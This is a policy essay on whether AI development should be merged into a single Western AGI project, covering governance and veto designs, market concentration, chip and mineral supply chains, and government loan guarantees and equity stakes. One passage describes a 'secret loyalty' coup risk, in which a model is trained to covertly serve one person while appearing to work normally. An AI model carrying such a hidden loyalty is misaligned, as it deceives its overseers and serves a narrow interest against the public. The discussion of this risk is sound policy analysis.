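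The most careful examination of this trade-off is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The paper tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but calls the question very uncertain.

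The first argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing. Competing developers have a reason to cut safety tests short so they can release a model first, and a merger would remove that reason. Forethought replies that regulation could also restrain them, and that competition has some good effects on safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to attract customers who want reliable products. A single project would lose these benefits, and its teams might still race one another.

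The effect on rivalry with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's compute could lengthen its lead, which would give it more time for caution. A project nine months ahead can stop for six months of testing and still be in front. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the Western project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it awkward to announce a pause.

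Belfield expects the involvement of allies to make the project less threatening. It is hard to start a large training run in secret when several governments must know its date, length and data, and it would also be hard to persuade them all to join a surprise attack. This seems right for a coalition in which allies take part in decisions, but in his design the US government would be the main decision-maker and the others would be "notified or consulted". Beijing would have little reason to expect allies in that role to restrain Washington.

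On theft, Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal staff. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth level. Reaching those levels would mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, which would drive away staff and slow research. He argues that companies won't take these measures unless the government helps them and imposes the same duty on their competitors.

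That argument supports a common security rule at least as well as a single project. Forethought thinks the US government could secure several developers, or require them to secure themselves. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would also be a more valuable target and might face attacks sooner. Including allies would give more people access. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb programme, was a British citizen.

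The two sides differ most over checks and balances. Forethought argues that a merger would remove them in several ways. Rival developers have the skill to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to compete, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system for itself and would probably work more closely with the US president than any one of several companies could.

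The most extreme risk Forethought raises is a coup. A small group with sole access to very capable AI might no longer need the cooperation of the many people who can now refuse an illegal order. One route is a "secret loyalty", in which somebody trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to work normally. Independent experts are more likely to discover this when several organisations build comparable systems. The danger depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace the people a coup now requires, and Forethought doesn't give a probability for that.

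Belfield replies that a partnership would be much more open than a secret national project. Parliaments would debate the funding, and companies and allies would insist on clear terms before investing. Even without votes, they could object or leave. But leaving gets harder as the project succeeds. An ally that withdraws during the pilot can return to buying from private developers, whereas after the fourth phase the best chips may go only to the partnership. The Netherlands could threaten to stop supplying lithography machines, but Britain and Australia have no comparable leverage.

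Some people favour a well-designed single project because they think one is coming anyway. Forethought disputes this by comparing revenue with cost. If training AGI costs $30 billion and the market is worth $70 billion, two developers that split the market equally each earn $35 billion and make a profit. If training costs $50 billion, both would lose money and only one could survive. Competition would probably lower prices, so a second developer would need a larger gap between revenue and cost than this example suggests. But high costs alone don't lead to a monopoly, and a government can use AI for national security through ordinary defence contracts with several companies.

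### Votes, keys and kill switches

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also proposes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce. The United States would run the project from day to day, but other countries would have real influence over a small number of major decisions, rather than only being consulted.

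Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a voting structure with nine founders, which are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would get 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that respect the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

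Under these rules, everyone else combined has 48 percent of the vote and could not outvote the United States. But major decisions need the support of six of the nine founders, so any four of the other eight could block one. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this six-founder requirement, which would be a serious loss. It also lets companies buy shares without votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone.

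Votes matter only if the country that hosts the machines respects them, so Forethought adds physical controls. Half of the computing would be outside the United States. The partners would encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, for example by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Imagine that the key to the encrypted model is the number 7, and that any two members should be able to recover it together:

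1. The designers pick a line that passes through 7 when x is 0, such as y = 7 + 3x.
2. The first member receives the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16).
3. Any two members can draw the line through their points and read off the 7.
4. One member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can start from any number.

Requiring three members takes a curve that three points are needed to determine, and higher thresholds follow the same pattern. Real systems use very large numbers and a different arithmetic. The method protects a stored model well, but running the model requires somebody to put the key together, and whoever controls the machines it runs on could then copy the unlocked model. Belfield describes a possible remedy, chips that start a large training run only after all the parties have approved it cryptographically. Engineers would still have to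 develop this and build it into new chips without slowing them down much.

The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. A veto for everyone has a price, though. If each of nine governments had a 2 percent chance each year of shutting the project down for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17 percent

Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse the switches anyway, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown, but it would also make a justified one less effective. The note tentatively favours a joint project of this kind, but its author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

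Another safeguard would limit the project to training and testing models, then passing slightly less advanced versions to several companies that adapt them and compete for customers. Forethought also suggests barring the project from political lobbying and from investing in media companies. Belfield wants oversight by Congress and the courts, and an international agency that checks whether licensed organisations copy a model or make it dangerous. A government can repeal any of these rules, and Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

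Several of the same controls would work without a merger. All developers could be required to get a central body's approval before any training run that would produce a much more capable model. Forethought also proposes making the leading developer sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Rivals would then never be more than a factor of ten behind in effective compute. The price would have to be set carefully, because if rivals could buy the earlier model for much less than it cost to train, the leader would have less reason to pay for the next one.

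## Would the concentration fade without the state?

A rule that makes the leading developer sell older models to its rivals is useful only if the rivals would otherwise stay behind. State aid, such as a ten-year loan or a reserved site, may prevent competition from growing if the leaders would otherwise soon lose their position. But a government that does nothing leaves the leaders in place if their advantage would last.

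### How fixed costs limit the number of firms

A developer's bill for research and training is the same for a thousand users or a billion. Suppose all developers together earn a yearly gross profit of $200 billion, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $40 billion a year. If they share the market equally, the number that can break even is

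$200 billion ÷ $40 billion = 5

A sixth firm would cut everybody's gross profit to about $33 billion, and somebody would have to leave. Now let the market grow by half while the frontier cost doubles:

$300 billion ÷ $80 billion = 3.75

Only three firms can cover their costs, because a fourth would leave each with $75 billion. The market has grown and supports fewer firms.

The real number could be lower, since price competition shrinks the gross profit that firms share. It could also be higher for some years, because Google and Meta can cover AI losses with money from advertising.

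In many industries a larger market makes room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. Where customers care about quality, firms compete by spending more on research or advertising. A larger market makes it worth spending more, so the cost of entry grows with the market.

For example, suppose five equal firms share the $300 billion market and each spends $40 billion. Each has a gross profit of $60 billion and keeps $20 billion. One firm then raises its spending to $60 billion, and its better model lifts its share from 20 to 30 percent. It now keeps $30 billion, while the other four keep $12.5 billion each. When the others match its spending, the shares return to 20 percent and all five make nothing. If one firm then spends $80 billion and the rest have to follow, two of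 the five must leave, even though nobody has shut them out.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI, though they don't use Sutton's model. They argue that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. Market growth pushes the other way, and they consider it unclear whether the market or the investment requirements will grow faster.

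The outcome depends heavily on how fast gross profit grows relative to the frontier cost. Suppose the market starts with five firms and the frontier cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the historical rate for the largest training runs. After four years, the market supports two firms if gross profit doubles each year and twelve if it triples. Anthropic's recent figures don't settle the matter, since its revenue and its compute bill have both been growing very fast.

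### How quickly a lead disappears

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A ten-year loan to today's leader would last about 70 times as long as that median lead.

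Followers are also fairly close behind. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, though some gaps are longer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, five months after the first closed model with a higher score, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June with a seven-month gap. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

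These lags may understate how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI warns that the index may overestimate some models because developers can tune them to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence of this among open-weight models.

Catching up has become much cheaper than leading, because the fixed cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly while the cost of being first keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet V4 Pro scores about 24 points higher. V4 Pro also roughly matches GPT-5, released in August 2025, which took nearly seven times as much computation by a more speculative estimate.

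Prices for users have also fallen. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, while quality improved. More recently, GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, came within about a point of GPT-5 on the index seven months after GPT-5's release. Smaller models do less calculation for each word, so they are usually cheaper to run.

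Low AI prices are poor evidence that concentration will fade. When rivals sell close substitutes, they may cut prices to barely above the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra thought this was happening in 2024. Prices that low leave nothing to pay for developing the next model. Korinek and Vipra also point out that online platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies.

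Customers also differ in what they need. A company that wants letters summarised can use a months-old free model, and it has many suppliers for that work. Anthropic's growth suggests that many other customers will pay for the newest capability even when a free model is only months behind.

### New chips from old companies

Nvidia faces more competition than it used to, mostly from chips that its largest customers design, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The market-share figures make the change look larger than it is. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024, and Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at 86 percent in 2025. TPUs are accelerators but not GPUs, so the second figure may include them while the first does not.

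If a developer moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's, concentration falls in the chip layer but may rise in the cloud layer, because Google mainly rents out its chips through its own data centres. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei are more independent of the American hyperscalers. But they have grown while sheltered by American export controls, and Beijing reportedly wants its national data centres to run mostly on their products, so their progress is weak evidence of what would happen in a market without the state.

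### Who has joined the frontier since 2023

Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear technological leader in the first draft of their paper, in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and users comparing the top-ranked model with the fourth-ranked one preferred the top model only about 58 percent of the time. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

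The sixteen had caught up with a model that was by then 20 months old, which is easier than catching the current leader. A more demanding test asks how long before each developer's best model another developer had already released a better one. These results come from Epoch AI's scores up to mid-June 2026:

| Developer | Best model and release date | Index score | Time since a rival first scored higher |
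|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | Led on release |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 161.0 | Seven weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 155.1 | Two weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 154.6 | Four months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | Six months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.7 | Seven months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.4 | Five months |
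| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.7 | Over eight months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 148.9 | Eight months |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the margin of error is at least two or three points in each direction. In Epoch AI's previous set of scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, high enough to have led for two weeks. The gap between the top three developers and most of the others is harder to attribute to measurement error.

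Only OpenAI led the index in 2023. Anthropic and Google have since led it, and xAI arguably did in July 2025, when its Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3 in one set of scores and led by less than 0.2 points in the other. So at most three other companies seem to have reached the top in three years. Google was already one of the world's richest companies, Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI was founded in March 2023. No company founded since then appears to have led.

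xAI's entry was still real, and it happened without a plan to create it. But its later record shows that a place at the top can be hard to keep. In April 2026 its newest model scored below the free Kimi K2.6 on the index, though one good release could reverse that. In the same year, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

Other would-be entrants gave up earlier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the founders realised rising costs left room for fewer firms. The buyers avoided formal acquisitions, which competition authorities could have reviewed more easily.

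### Why taking turns is not entry

If three companies of equal size took turns releasing a better model, with one release every seven weeks for ten years, the lead would change about 74 times. If no fourth company joined and each firm kept a third of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would stay at 3,333 throughout. Customers would gain from the competition, but a startup would be no closer to entering the market than at the start, and a government that wanted a frontier model would have the same three suppliers to choose from.

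On the June scores of Epoch AI's index, the leading model changed six times between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The leading company changed only twice, when Google overtook OpenAI and when OpenAI retook the lead. The other four times, one OpenAI model replaced another. Using the previous scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro would add two changes of leading company, but they would still be between Google and OpenAI.

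A state plan could therefore keep newcomers out without weakening the competition for first place. If it gives three developers the best sites of the next decade, those three can go on overtaking one another, but the plan would harm a fourth developer that might otherwise have found a site.

### What the leaders have already reserved

Korinek and Vipra argue that the early leaders have an advantage in scarce inputs because they secured them first. For example, early developers collected text from a largely open internet. By 2024, 79 percent of news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and a newcomer can expect similar treatment. Experienced researchers also prefer employers with plenty of compute, so an entrant has to offer them higher pay to move. Developers can replace some human text with model-generated text, but this means spending more on compute.

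Existing chips are a weaker barrier to entry than they look, because they become outdated within a few years and every developer has to buy new ones. Access to the next generation matters more. During the 2025 shortage of advanced packaging and memory, a small chip designer had to wait or outbid the four largest.

A grid connection keeps its value much longer. Akimitsu reports that power projects totalling about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and that the typical wait has grown from under two years in 2008 to about five. If training costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, a leading training run will cost about 80 times as much after a five-year wait. An entrant can avoid the queue by renting space in a data centre that already has power, but the owner will often be a hyperscaler with its own AI business.

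Government can't simply withdraw from this part of the market, because regulators set the rules for grid connections and public authorities issue the permits. Ending subsidies therefore wouldn't shorten anyone's wait. The leaders already have more connected sites, so faster decisions for every applicant would probably help newcomers most, while priority for a few named projects would do the opposite.

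Korinek and Vipra also describe an advantage that could reinforce itself. A laboratory with better models can use them to write code and run research, and so build its next model faster than its rivals. If this effect were already dominant, leads should have been getting longer. The seven-week median is evidence against that so far, but that could change once models do more of the research.

### Concentration built at the refinery

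Minerals would seem the least likely part of the chain to open up, since nobody can move an ore deposit. Akimitsu argues that for most of them the ore isn't the problem. He compares each country's share of reserves, meaning the deposits that companies can mine profitably at current prices, with its share of refining or processing:

| Mineral | China's share of world reserves | China's share of refining or processing |
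|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 1.3% | 79% |
| Graphite | 32% | 93% |
| Rare earths | 52% | 90% |

Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Mining is more concentrated than reserves for all five minerals with reported reserves, and refining is more concentrated than mining for the four of them with refining data. Akimitsu concludes that people built this concentration and that others can therefore build an alternative.

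The market is unlikely to reduce the concentration unaided. A new refiner faces the threat of a price war and can't collect payment for the security benefit it provides. It also competes with producers who have spent two decades learning to refine cheaply. Its first tonnes will cost more than theirs, and it may never sell enough to bring its costs down to their level.

Akimitsu thinks competition law can do little about this concentration. An authority can review a merger between a cloud company and a model developer, but it can't demand documents from a foreign state's refineries or create a second lithography company. Governments have to use export controls, industrial policy and new suppliers instead.

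This argument is right about states and about missing competitors, but it goes too far for companies such as TSMC and ASML, because competition authorities can act against foreign firms that sell in their markets, and have done so. An authority could, for instance, challenge a contract that reserves most of a packaging plant's output for years. That might give smaller chip designers a share of existing capacity, though it wouldn't add any.

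Industrial policy can reach these layers, but governments often overlook them. Liu and Turobov report that a third of the 137 elements in their supply chain map are not mentioned in any of the 117 policy documents they examined. Four elements, including public subsidy and standards, account for roughly a third of all references.

### The gallium test

Gallium should be the easiest case, because existing alumina refineries can recover it by adding equipment. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but extract almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites a 2016 assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times current production. If Western plants accounted for a third of that potential output, they could supply more gallium than the whole world now uses.

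The history supports the claim that people built this concentration, but it doesn't support leaving the market alone, because each gallium producer outside China that quit had a sound commercial reason. New projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States followed China's 2023 export controls, but most are still just announcements. Only about nine of the 909 tonnes of low-purity gallium produced worldwide in 2025 came from outside China.

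Keeping a second source alive need not be expensive. Suppose new plants can produce 100 tonnes a year at $600 a kilogram, and Chinese producers respond by cutting their price to $300. A government that guarantees the higher price pays the difference:

100,000 kg × $300 = $30 million a year

At these prices, which are invented to show the scale, Pax Silica's proposed $250 million fund could pay that bill for about eight years and secure a tenth of world supply.

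Supplies of other minerals are harder to diversify. A new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and few rare-earth refining plants exist outside China. Substitutes can also increase concentration. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke instead of mining it, but China's share of the battery-grade synthetic material is 91 to 94 percent, higher than its share of mined graphite. The process needs cheap electricity, so production concentrates where that is available.

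### A second source for packaging or lithography

Akimitsu does not estimate how long it would take, or how much it would cost, to open the two most concentrated steps in chipmaking to competition, and the two steps pose very different problems. In advanced packaging, companies other than TSMC already have about 10 percent of the market, but to gain share they must grow faster than TSMC. If demand doubles while they raise their share to 30 percent, they will need six times their present output.

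A packaging plant is a large but ordinary investment. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so four to five years is a reasonable guess for a packaging plant, which is less complex. If the plant cost $5 billion, the 35 percent American tax credit would cover up to $1.75 billion. The shortage also gives chip designers a reason to pay for new capacity. Some diversification would probably happen without the state, but perhaps only for the few customers that can make large commitments in advance.

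Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines have only one supplier, so there is no existing rival that could expand production. Industrial work on these machines began in the 1990s, and chipmakers first used them for mass production around 2019. A newcomer could learn from published research, but it would also need suppliers whose mirrors and light sources match those in existing machines.

Suppose a company trying to compete with ASML spends $2 billion a year for 15 years before its first sale. With 8 percent interest, that comes to about $54 billion. To recover it over the following 15 years, the company needs a gross profit of roughly $6.3 billion a year from a market it must share with ASML, which has already paid for its own development and can afford to cut prices. No private investor would accept those terms, so only a government is likely to pay. China has had the strongest reason to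 do so since the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to it in 2022, so the first alternative to ASML may be one American and European chipmakers are not allowed to use.

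## Who bears the losses and who receives the gains

If a government is the only investor willing to fund a rival to ASML, taxpayers will lose money if the rival fails, but whether they gain if it succeeds depends on the terms of the funding. The government can give the company $1 billion, lend it the money, or use it to buy a tenth of the company. Each option can pay for the same factory, but they differ in who receives the income and who has control.

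### A loan guarantee, worked through

Suppose an AI company borrows $10 billion to build data centres. Lenders think it might fail, so they charge 9 percent. The government then promises to repay them if the company can't, and they accept 5 percent. The company saves

$10 billion × (0.09 − 0.05) = $400 million a year

Taxpayers have taken over the risk. If the company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year, and the government would recover half of the money, the expected loss is

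0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $250 million a year

If the government charges no fee, the company gains the whole $400 million, though competition may force it to pass some of this on to customers. Taxpayers lose $250 million on average. The remaining $150 million is what lenders had charged on top of the expected loss, because defaults tend to come in a slump, when losing money hurts most. The guarantee transfers this risk to taxpayers without compensating them.

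In most years the government pays nothing, and in one bad year it pays $5 billion. Over ten years, the chance of that bad year is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

The officials who signed the guarantee may well have left by then.

A fee of $250 million a year would let taxpayers break even on average and still save the company $150 million. The government could also ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. They are worthless if the company fails but can be worth a great deal if it thrives.

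A competitor with the same debt and no guarantee pays $400 million more in interest every year. It may also have to build less, because lenders finance only part of a project and the owners must supply the rest. With $2 billion of its own money, a company can build a $5 billion data centre if lenders cover 60 percent of the cost, and a $10 billion one if they cover 80 percent. If lenders will cover 80 percent with the guarantee but only 60 percent without it, the favoured company can build twice as much as a competitor with the same money and equally good engineers.

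### The backstop dispute

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025 that a government "backstop" could lower the cost of financing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a project that lenders will cover. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She retracted the remark the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its own commitments.

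Altman went further the next day, saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, promised that there would be no federal bailout, writing, "If one fails, others will take its place" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). That is a good answer when a company fails because a rival has beaten it, but a weaker one if demand for AI falls short, because several developers could then fail together.

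Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded, because he still wanted a wider tax credit. On 27 October, Lehane had asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres and grid equipment such as transformers. He also wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers. Altman repeated the tax credit request on 7 November, arguing that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in AI, according to Business Day (2025). That argument is reasonable for a transformer factory, since anyone can buy its transformers, but it is weaker for data centres because OpenAI is planning some of the largest.

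The tax credit could also cost the public more than the guarantee that caused the uproar. On a $10 billion data centre, a 35 percent credit costs $3.5 billion whether the company succeeds or fails. The guarantee in the example has a 40 percent chance of costing $5 billion over ten years, or $2 billion on average. Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* explains that a company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it in cash. The credit would therefore help loss-making firms too. If all of Stargate's $500 billion had qualified, the credit would have been $175 billion. Much of this would have gone first to firms such as Oracle, which own the equipment OpenAI rents.

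Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Sacks on 18 November whether the administration had prepared a backstop and how taxpayers would share in its benefits (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not replied ten weeks later, when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman. She pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not support for the whole industry, which would help OpenAI a great deal. She also asked whether OpenAI would share any gains from public support with taxpayers.

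Warren estimated that OpenAI's revenue would fall up to $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. The estimate is rough because it omits about $90 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap, and the company's other costs, which would widen it. Her claim about who would lose first is better supported. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so without a guarantee a default would hit the partners and their lenders before it reached taxpayers.

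### What the requests have produced

Congress has not widened the credit. It still covers only factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, according to Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near*. The Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, support an extension. The Cato Institute estimates that a permanent credit would cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years.

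Data centres have become unpopular. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Senator Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee in January, has drafted a tax on data centres' revenue. He and several other senators would also stop data centre owners from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. A new tax credit for data centres looks unlikely in the 120th Congress.

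OpenAI has sought a guarantee from Nvidia instead. Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost* reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of lease payments and construction debt for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. SoftBank is developing the campus, and OpenAI hopes to rent it. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Nvidia had cut its proposed initial commitment to less than $120 billion. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia's shareholders would bear the guaranteed losses if OpenAI defaulted. They would also gain from the campus, because it would use Nvidia's chips.

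The public contributes to the Ohio campus in another way. The site is on federal land, and its electricity would come from a power project that the US government controls and Japan pays for under a trade agreement. Mint reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has a key role in deciding who gets the power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have also talked to him about the site. A cheap price would be worth a lot to whoever wins. If OpenAI paid $10 less per megawatt-hour than another company would have offered, its yearly gain at full power would be

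10,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $10 = $876 million

An auction would give most of that money to the owner of the power project. A minister who decided privately could leave it with the tenant, and no subsidy would appear in the budget.

### Shares that bring money but little control

The government's largest shareholding is the 9.9 percent of Intel that it agreed to take in August 2025 in place of $8.9 billion in unpaid awards. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

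According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, the government's Intel stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion. Dagens' *Billions gone missing* gives a more recent estimate of around $42 billion, but about a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. Even if the share price had collapsed, taxpayers would have been no worse off financially than with the grants, which would have given them no shares. Intel's other shareholders bore the loss, because they had expected the same money without giving up part of the company.

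Intel has also reported $9.9 billion in chip tax credits, by the Cato Institute's count, and gave no shares in return. Taxpayers own a tenth of the company because of a separate, slightly smaller sum.

The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 15 completed deals, four partly completed and 22 that had only been announced. CBS News used Cato's total for its 1 December 2026 headline, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which overstates what the government owns. Some of the completed deals also give the government warrants instead of shares. The sums range from billions of dollars for Intel to $35.6 million for a tenth of the mineral explorer Trilogy Metals.

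The US government could take a stake in Nvidia next. Officials told the news outlet Semafor that Trump was seriously considering one but had not yet raised it with the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. In a television interview on 23 November, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

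The Intel deal would be hard to copy with Nvidia, which has no comparable grants to convert into shares, as The Business Times points out. The government would have to buy shares or offer something else in return. Nvidia clearly wants Washington's permission to sell more chips abroad, but taking shares in exchange for export licences would raise the same conflict as taking 15 percent of its H20 revenue.

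### Votes and golden shares

Suppose a foreign company offers to buy a chipmaker in which the US government owns 10 percent. Other owners holding 48 percent of all shares favour the sale, and those holding the remaining 42 percent oppose it.

- **Shares without votes.** The sale goes ahead by 48 to 42, and the government receives a tenth of the price.
- **Voting shares.** The government votes against, and the sale fails by 52 to 48.
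- **A golden share.** This is a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The government could stop the sale even if every other owner wanted it, and it would not need the 10 percent.

The United States took a golden share in US Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. When US Steel later planned to stop production at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the workers, the administration made it continue processing steel there, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*. The golden share has no monetary value, so it gave the government control but no income, whereas the Intel deal gave it a financial stake with little control.

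The percentage of shares can also be a poor guide to control, because the contract may add other rights. In September 2026 the Pentagon committed $450 million to Elmet, which makes tungsten and molybdenum materials for weapons. The Pentagon's votes are initially limited to 19.9 percent, but it can appoint a director, and Elmet needs its consent for some financing, dividends and any change of control. The Pentagon can also reserve the funded projects' entire output for national defence, which could matter more to Elmet's commercial customers than any shareholder vote.

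Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department asked for 51 percent of Pure Lithium in return for arranging $1 billion to build a factory. With a 51 percent stake, the government has little need for special rights because it can outvote all other shareholders. The startup would have run the factory without owning it. It offered 9.9 percent instead, and the two sides did not agree.

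### From 5 percent to 50 percent of the AI developers

None of these deals gives the public a stake in a frontier AI developer. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed one way to do so, a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). By June, White House officials were discussing a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting a 5 percent stake in each of the leading AI companies, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

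Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent and would make the transfer compulsory. He would spend the money on health care, education, housing and other public goods, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Trump has said that he and Sanders are not far apart on the economics, but Sanders is asking for ten times as much as Altman, whose version the companies could refuse. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, dislikes both proposals. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he warned against nationalisation.

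Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A 5 percent stake would then be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

The United States has about 267 million adults, so this comes to roughly $160 each, once. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Company and valuation | 5% stake | Per US adult | 50% stake | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $160 | $426 billion | $1,600 |
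| OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $260 | $700 billion | $2,600 |
| Anthropic at $900 billion | $45 billion | $170 | $450 billion | $1,700 |

OpenAI was seeking new money at a $1.4 trillion valuation in September 2026, according to Bloomberg, so investors had not yet agreed to that figure.

Households would get these amounts only if the fund sold all its shares. A fund that kept most of them and paid out 4 percent of their value each year would give each adult about $6 a year from the first stake in the table, or $64 from Sanders's version. In late 2025 OpenAI did not expect to make a profit before 2030, so for some years the fund might have to sell shares to make even these payments.

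A 50 percent stake would probably be worth less than half of today's valuation. Investors would pay less for the remaining shares if they feared another transfer, and the companies still need their money. If OpenAI's value fell by a quarter, the public's half would be worth about $320 billion instead of $426 billion. A government with half of the votes could also block any shareholder decision, whereas 5 percent of the votes would rarely change one.

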